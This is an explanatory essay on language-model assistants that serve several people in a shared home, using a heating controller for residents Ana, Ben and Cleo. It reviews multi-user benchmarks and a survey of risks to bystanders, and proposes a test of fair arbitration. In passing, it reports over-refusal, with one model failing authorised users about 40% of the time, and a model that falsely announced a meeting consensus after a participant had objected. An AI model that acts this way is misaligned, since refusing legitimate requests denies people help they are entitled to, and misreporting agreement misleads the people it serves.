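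For heating, researchers could record room temperatures, bills and each resident's daily reports of comfort in real homes. They could fit the simulated residents to data from the first half of the winter, then check whether the simulation predicts what the real residents report in the second half. If it does, researchers could reasonably use it to narrow down which rules to try in a home. They would still have to ask the residents whether the chosen rule was fair, because people might mind being overruled by a formula more than losing an argument with someone they live with.

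## Tests of language-model assistants with several users

The simulated agents in those studies received people's values as numbers, whereas a language model can take them in ordinary words. Ana could tell the heating controller that the cold gets into her chest, and Cleo could say that money is tight until payday, without anyone having to turn either remark into a numerical weight. That makes language models attractive for a shared home, but developers have built them mainly to serve one person at a time.

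### One user by design

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as instructions from the business that deployed the model, the user's words, or the model's own replies. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* points out that the usual formats have no label for a second user. If Ana and Cleo both write to the controller, its software has to put both their messages under the user label, perhaps with "Ana says" and "Cleo says" in front.

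Training reinforces the assumption. The model first learns to imitate good replies, and each example pairs one conversation with one reply. Raters then compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a second model that gives every reply a single score. In the usual method, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Suppose the living room is at 20 °C and the raters are Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana and Ben prefer a reply that turns the heating up, and Cleo prefers one that leaves it alone. A chance of two-thirds corresponds to a gap in scores of about 0.69, so the model learns that turning the heating up is the better reply. The score doesn't record that it was worse for Cleo.

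This gives a reason to expect trouble with groups, but doesn't prove that models can't handle them. A model trained on many conversations among several people may still have learned to tell the speakers apart.

### Three tasks in an imaginary company

To find out, the same paper first sets out what an agent with several users should do. It should choose the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), for a in F.

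U is how well the action serves each user, w is that user's weight, and F is the set of actions that the rules allow. One kind of rule forbids the agent from satisfying a lower-ranking person to the detriment of a higher-ranking one. Another determines who may see which information.

The weights can decide the outcome. With the benefits from the earlier example, 22 °C beats 20 °C by 19 to 18 when everyone counts equally, but 20 °C wins by 22 to 20 if Cleo counts double. After ten at night, the house limit removes both options from F.

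The researchers then built Muses-Bench, a set of tests in which a model serves the staff of a fictional company. In the first task, several people send instructions, and the model has to follow the higher-ranking person's when they conflict. One part of the task checks whether the model accepts the right requests, and another checks whether its replies meet the requirements in those requests, such as a word limit.

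The score for accepting requests, called F1, penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. Suppose Ben outranks the others and wants the living room at 21 °C, Cleo wants it at 16 °C, and Ana wants the bathroom warm at seven. The model should accept Ben's and Ana's requests. If it accepts Ben's and Cleo's instead, only one of its two acceptances is correct. F1 is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the sum of the number of requests the model accepted and the number it should have accepted, which here gives 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

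In the second task, the model guards confidential information and has a list of people who may see it. It must help the people on the list and refuse everyone else, even those who keep asking. The researchers score protection and helpfulness separately, because a model could protect the information by refusing everyone.

The third task is to find a meeting time that suits all the required participants. In half of the 216 scenarios they give their availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask for some of it. Another language model plays the participants.

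The researchers tested 26 models. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Accepting the right requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised people | Scheduling meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
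| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had the highest average score, although several other models were better at accepting legitimate requests. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked information but failed to help authorised users about 40% of the time. A heating controller that behaved this way would keep Ana's bronchitis private from Ben, but it might also refuse to tell Ana what it had recorded about her.

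Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and those would probably score higher, but scores haven't risen steadily from one version to the next. On accepting the right requests, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol 96.9. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer than half of the requests that it should have. If the maker of a heating controller switched to a new model, the controller could handle Ana's requests quite differently, even though nobody in the household had changed a setting.

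### How much harm the conflict does

GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when users' instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted, so its failure rate more than doubled. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2% to 91.2%, and Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%.

The conflict may not account for the whole drop, because the requests in those scenarios may also have been harder in themselves. The researchers checked this with four older models by giving them only the top-ranking person's request from each scenario. Accuracy rose by 11.0 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, so the competing requests had caused some of their errors. It hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so something other than the competing requests must explain those two models' errors. The paper doesn't report this check for GPT-5.6-Sol or GLM-5.3.

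The researchers tried giving the models a register of everyone's identity and authority, with an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and made no clear difference to the other two models. A longer prompt about who decides what in Ana's home could therefore make the assistant less accurate, so the manufacturer would have to test it on the model it planned to use.

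Job titles may also influence whom a model treats as being in charge, even when the prompt assigns authority differently. In another version of the task, the prompt gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and said that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models performed just as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles. In a home, labels such as "landlord", "dad" or "guest" could have a similar effect. If Ana's controller had a record that Ben set it up, the household would want to know whether this alone gave him more influence.

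### Keeping track of who said what

Scheduling was the hardest task for most of the models, and even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of the cases. Missing information explains some of the difficulty. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2% of the time when participants gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask for it.

Dealing with several people seems to matter more. The researchers replaced the participants with one organiser who knew everyone's calendar, and kept the meeting and its constraints the same. Success rates for the four models tested this way rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had all the information from the start. A heating company could apply this by keeping each resident's requests in a separate record and giving the model a tidy summary instead of a long shared conversation.

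A participant named Rupert told Llama 3 70B that he couldn't meet on Wednesday at 10:30 because of system maintenance. The model then announced a consensus on that time and told Rupert that it had found a time that worked for him as well. This failure would be especially annoying at home. A controller that told Ana "everyone is happy with 18 °C" after she had objected would leave her cold and misreport her views to Ben and Cleo.

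Success rates depend on who plays the participants. The rates fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker language model played that role, and real people would behave differently from either model.

Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting information also fell over long conversations, from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A household would talk to its controller for years, and Ana might mention her diagnosis in the first week, so the controller would have to keep it private for all that time.

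### Obeying a ranking

All these scores measure how well a model follows the rules it is given. The prompt ranks the users in the first task and lists who may see the information in the second. In the third, required participants count equally, and the model has to find a time that suits them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* acknowledges that it tests compliance with a given policy and leaves the weighing of people's preferences to future work. It also states that its fixed hierarchy isn't a recommendation and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision.

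If the policy in Ana's home puts the account holder's wishes first, a model that sets 21 °C for Ben every evening scores 100%, even though Ana is two degrees too cold all winter. A model that raises the temperature in response to her cough loses marks for disobeying the policy. A high score therefore doesn't show that the rule was fair, or that the model could have thought of a better one. The benchmark is still useful because a household that has agreed on a fair rule needs a model that will follow it, and 86.8% would be a poor record for someone who depended on the other 13.2% of cases.

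Scheduling comes closest to a household decision, but a good meeting time often suits everybody who has to attend. No single temperature can satisfy both Ana, who wants 23 °C, and Cleo, who wants 16 °C, so an assistant can ask all the right questions, remember all the answers and still have to decide who gives way.

### Three housemates and sixty rules

One test, in *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025), included a thermostat shared by three fictional housemates. One wanted warmth while studying, one wanted to cap the temperature to save money, and one wanted it cooler for parties and warmer for workouts. They had agreed on a normal setting of 70 °F (21 °C) and agreed to settle conflicts by discussion. The other two scenarios concerned meeting rooms at a consulting firm and a robot in a care facility. Each scenario had 60 rules about people's schedules and preferences, and 12 conflicts.

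The researchers compared a single GPT-4 agent with a team of three agents. In the team, one agent broke the job into questions such as "What is Blaine's schedule?", another looked up the answers in the residents' documents, and the third wrote the plan and explained it. Each system planned five weekdays three times for every scenario.

The single agent took account of only about half the rules and, in its worst scenario, resolved about 30% of the conflicts. The team did clearly better in all three scenarios. These scores are out of date, because GPT-4 is several generations old and sixty short rules are little text for a current model. It is still useful to know that the single agent often failed to resolve a conflict because it had overlooked one of the preferences involved. A controller that overlooks Cleo's request for a cap won't detect a conflict, and may mistakenly report that 23 °C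 suits everyone.

As in Muses-Bench, a conflict counted as resolved only if the system resolved it in the expected way. A researcher who had designed the scenarios wrote the reference solutions. In the care facility, the robot had to serve residents in alphabetical order of first name whenever their wishes conflicted, so a system would earn full marks for always favouring Ana over Ben and Cleo. For the thermostat, the planning agent had instructions to give no answer that conflicted with any rule or preference, which is impossible when one person in a household wants 16 °C and another wants 23 °C.

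Lee and colleagues also asked 12 people to try the team of agents for about an hour each. Ten thought finding and resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, since people find it tiring and unpleasant. One said it "prevents unnecessary arguments or assumptions". For more serious decisions, participants imagined the system suggesting a solution and people confirming it.

Seven participants ran into mistakes or inconsistent decisions by the system. One said, "Sometimes it followed my preferences at the expense of my roommate's," and added that at other times it did the opposite. Participants wanted to see which rules the system had considered, which it had missed and where it was unsure.

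These opinions are weak evidence against the worry that people would miss negotiating with each other, because the participants were planning for imaginary people. None of them had to sleep in a cold room afterwards or face a housemate who hadn't got their way. The actors who improvised scenes with smart products also had imaginary problems, but they had to act them out with someone refusing their requests, and they minded much more.

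### One agent or several

Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, argue that teams of agents are slow and coordinate badly. They instead trained one small model to balance the needs of everyone at home, including children, older people and neurodivergent people. In one of their examples, a child wants bright lights and a neurodivergent resident needs dim ones.

They report that their single-agent model beat a system of several agents, but the abstract and introduction give different figures. The first number in each pair below is for the single agent.

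| | Abstract | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 76% against 70% | 94% against 88% |
| Fairness | 90% against 85% | 82% against 61% |
| Safety violations | 0% against 7% | 1.5% against 4.2% |

The measures are also worded slightly differently, so the figures may come from different tests. But a reader can't tell whether the fairness advantage was 5 points or 21, so neither figure is a good basis for choosing a design for Ana's home.

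### When household automations conflict

Residents also instruct a home through automations, which keep running even after residents have forgotten them. Suppose Ana's automation turns on the heater when the room is cool, and Cleo's, meant to prevent mould, opens a motorised window when the room gets warm. The heater warms the room, the window opens, the room cools and the heater starts again. Neither automation contains any reference to the other, so someone reading them separately would find nothing wrong.

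*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a system built to catch such cases before they happen. It gives a language model a map of the home that shows where each device is and what it can affect, so the model can follow the chain from heater to temperature to window. The researchers tested it on 203 automation rules in 70 simulated flats, where 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict.

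| What the model had | Conflicting rules found, of 88 | False alarms, of 115 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| The rules and the map | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| The rules, the map and seven examples | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

All the tests used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the map made a large difference. The system would probably do worse in real homes than in the last row, because Marghalani and colleagues wrote some of the examples to address false alarms they had seen in the same flats. They acknowledge that the perfect record on false alarms is likely optimistic. Before they added examples, the system found only 16 of the 31 conflicts that arose through a change in the room's air or light, as with the heater and the window.

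When the system finds a conflict, it explains the chain of causes and proposes a repair, such as an extra condition or a different order of priority. It can't delete rules, and it can't change anything until a person approves. After a change, it checks whether the conflict has gone.

Requiring approval is sensible, but the household still has to decide whose approval counts. The loop would stop if the window stayed shut while the heater was on, which favors Ana's warmth, or if the heater stayed off while the window was open, which favors Cleo's fresh air. A screen that presented either repair as a technical fix would hide that choice. If only Ben can log in, he would be choosing between Ana and Cleo. It would be fairer to ask everyone whose automation is about to change. The evaluation measured how well the system found conflicts, so it doesn't show whether the repairs worked or whether residents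 would have liked them.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) is a larger test of how well language models run a home, with 1,100 tasks in simulated homes of up to 135 devices. Each task has one user instruction, one user memory and one goal, and none of the seven categories tests conflicts between residents. In one example, a user feels chilly and wants the rooms "I usually use" set to last night's temperature. The test checks whether the model finds those rooms, but not whether anyone else is using them.

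The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 85.2% of the tasks when it could query and operate the home step by step. It did worst at setting up automations, where it succeeded in 64.0% of tasks. Models also did worse in larger homes. Models therefore still made errors when serving a single resident, and a controller that had chosen a fair schedule for Ana, Ben and Cleo might then set it up wrongly. A test of arbitration should record unfair choices separately from errors in carrying them out.

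### People who never gave an instruction

None of these tests includes anyone like the friend on Ana's sofa. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies, published between 2023 and September 2026, of how an assistant built for one user affects other people. Together, the studies describe 118 separate risks.

Some people become involved because an assistant has information about them. If Ben lets an assistant read his messages and calendar, it could infer that Ana has been seeing a lung specialist, though Ana never told it anything. Others become involved because a microphone or camera picks them up. An assistant may mistake a bystander's voice for the user's, so if the friend said on the phone that the flat was boiling, the controller might turn the heating down.

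Sharing an account can also change how people treat each other. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, people who shared an account left out sensitive details or deleted their history because others could read it. Private questions about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation. Ana might ask the controller whether Cleo was being unreasonable, and Cleo might read the question the next morning.

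Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of the 118 risks and had only proposed responses to another 70. Chen and colleagues found no response to the remaining 16. They also found no demonstrated method that reliably turns several people's preferences into a workable and fair plan, which is the finding most relevant to home heating. In a test of group travel planning, for example, agents missed some travellers' preferences, broke some of the group's constraints and served some people better than others.

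The review included only studies that described a risk, so it can't show how often these risks occur or whether shared assistants do more good than harm. Its list is a useful guide to what to look for in a home, although only six of the 118 risks came from households and families.

### What a test of fair arbitration would measure

People who think carefully about the household could reasonably choose 19, 20 or 21 °C, so a test of fairness can't mark each temperature right or wrong, but it can check whether the model responds to the right details. Testers could describe Ana, Ben and Cleo without saying who outranks whom, ask the model for a setpoint, then change one detail at a time.

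| Change | What the setpoint should do |
|---|---|
| Cleo's message comes before Ana's instead of after it | Stay the same |
| The account belongs to Ana instead of Ben | Stay the same |
| Ben makes his request in ten forceful lines instead of one | Stay the same |
| Cleo asks for 10 °C instead of 16 °C, with the same budget and the same reasons | Stay about the same |
| Ana comes down with bronchitis | Rise, or stay the same if it was already high enough |
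| The price of gas doubles | Fall, but not to a level that endangers Ana |

If moving the account from Ben to Ana raised the temperature from 20 to 22 °C, the model would be favouring account holders, whatever the ideal temperature is. Testers would need to repeat each version many times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. The fourth row is debatable, because a household might decide to take requests at face value. Testers should settle such points with residents before seeing any results.

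The test should also run over a simulated winter rather than a single evening. It should report results for each person, including the most evenings in a row that person lost, because a household average could look acceptable even if one person was cold every night.

The test should also cover how the model communicates with people. Testers could count how often it claims an agreement that nobody made, reveals Ana's illness to explain a decision, or decides alone when it should have asked. They could also include people who are affected by the temperature but can't message the model, such as the friend on the sofa and a small child, and see whether the model considers them at all.

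After that, real households would have to try it. The trial suggested earlier, in which some households decide by discussion and others use an agent, could include a third group that takes the median of the residents' requests. Researchers should question the residents in private and pay particular attention to whoever had lost most often. If residents found the model no fairer than the median, the household would do better with the median, which costs almost nothing to run and is much easier to explain.
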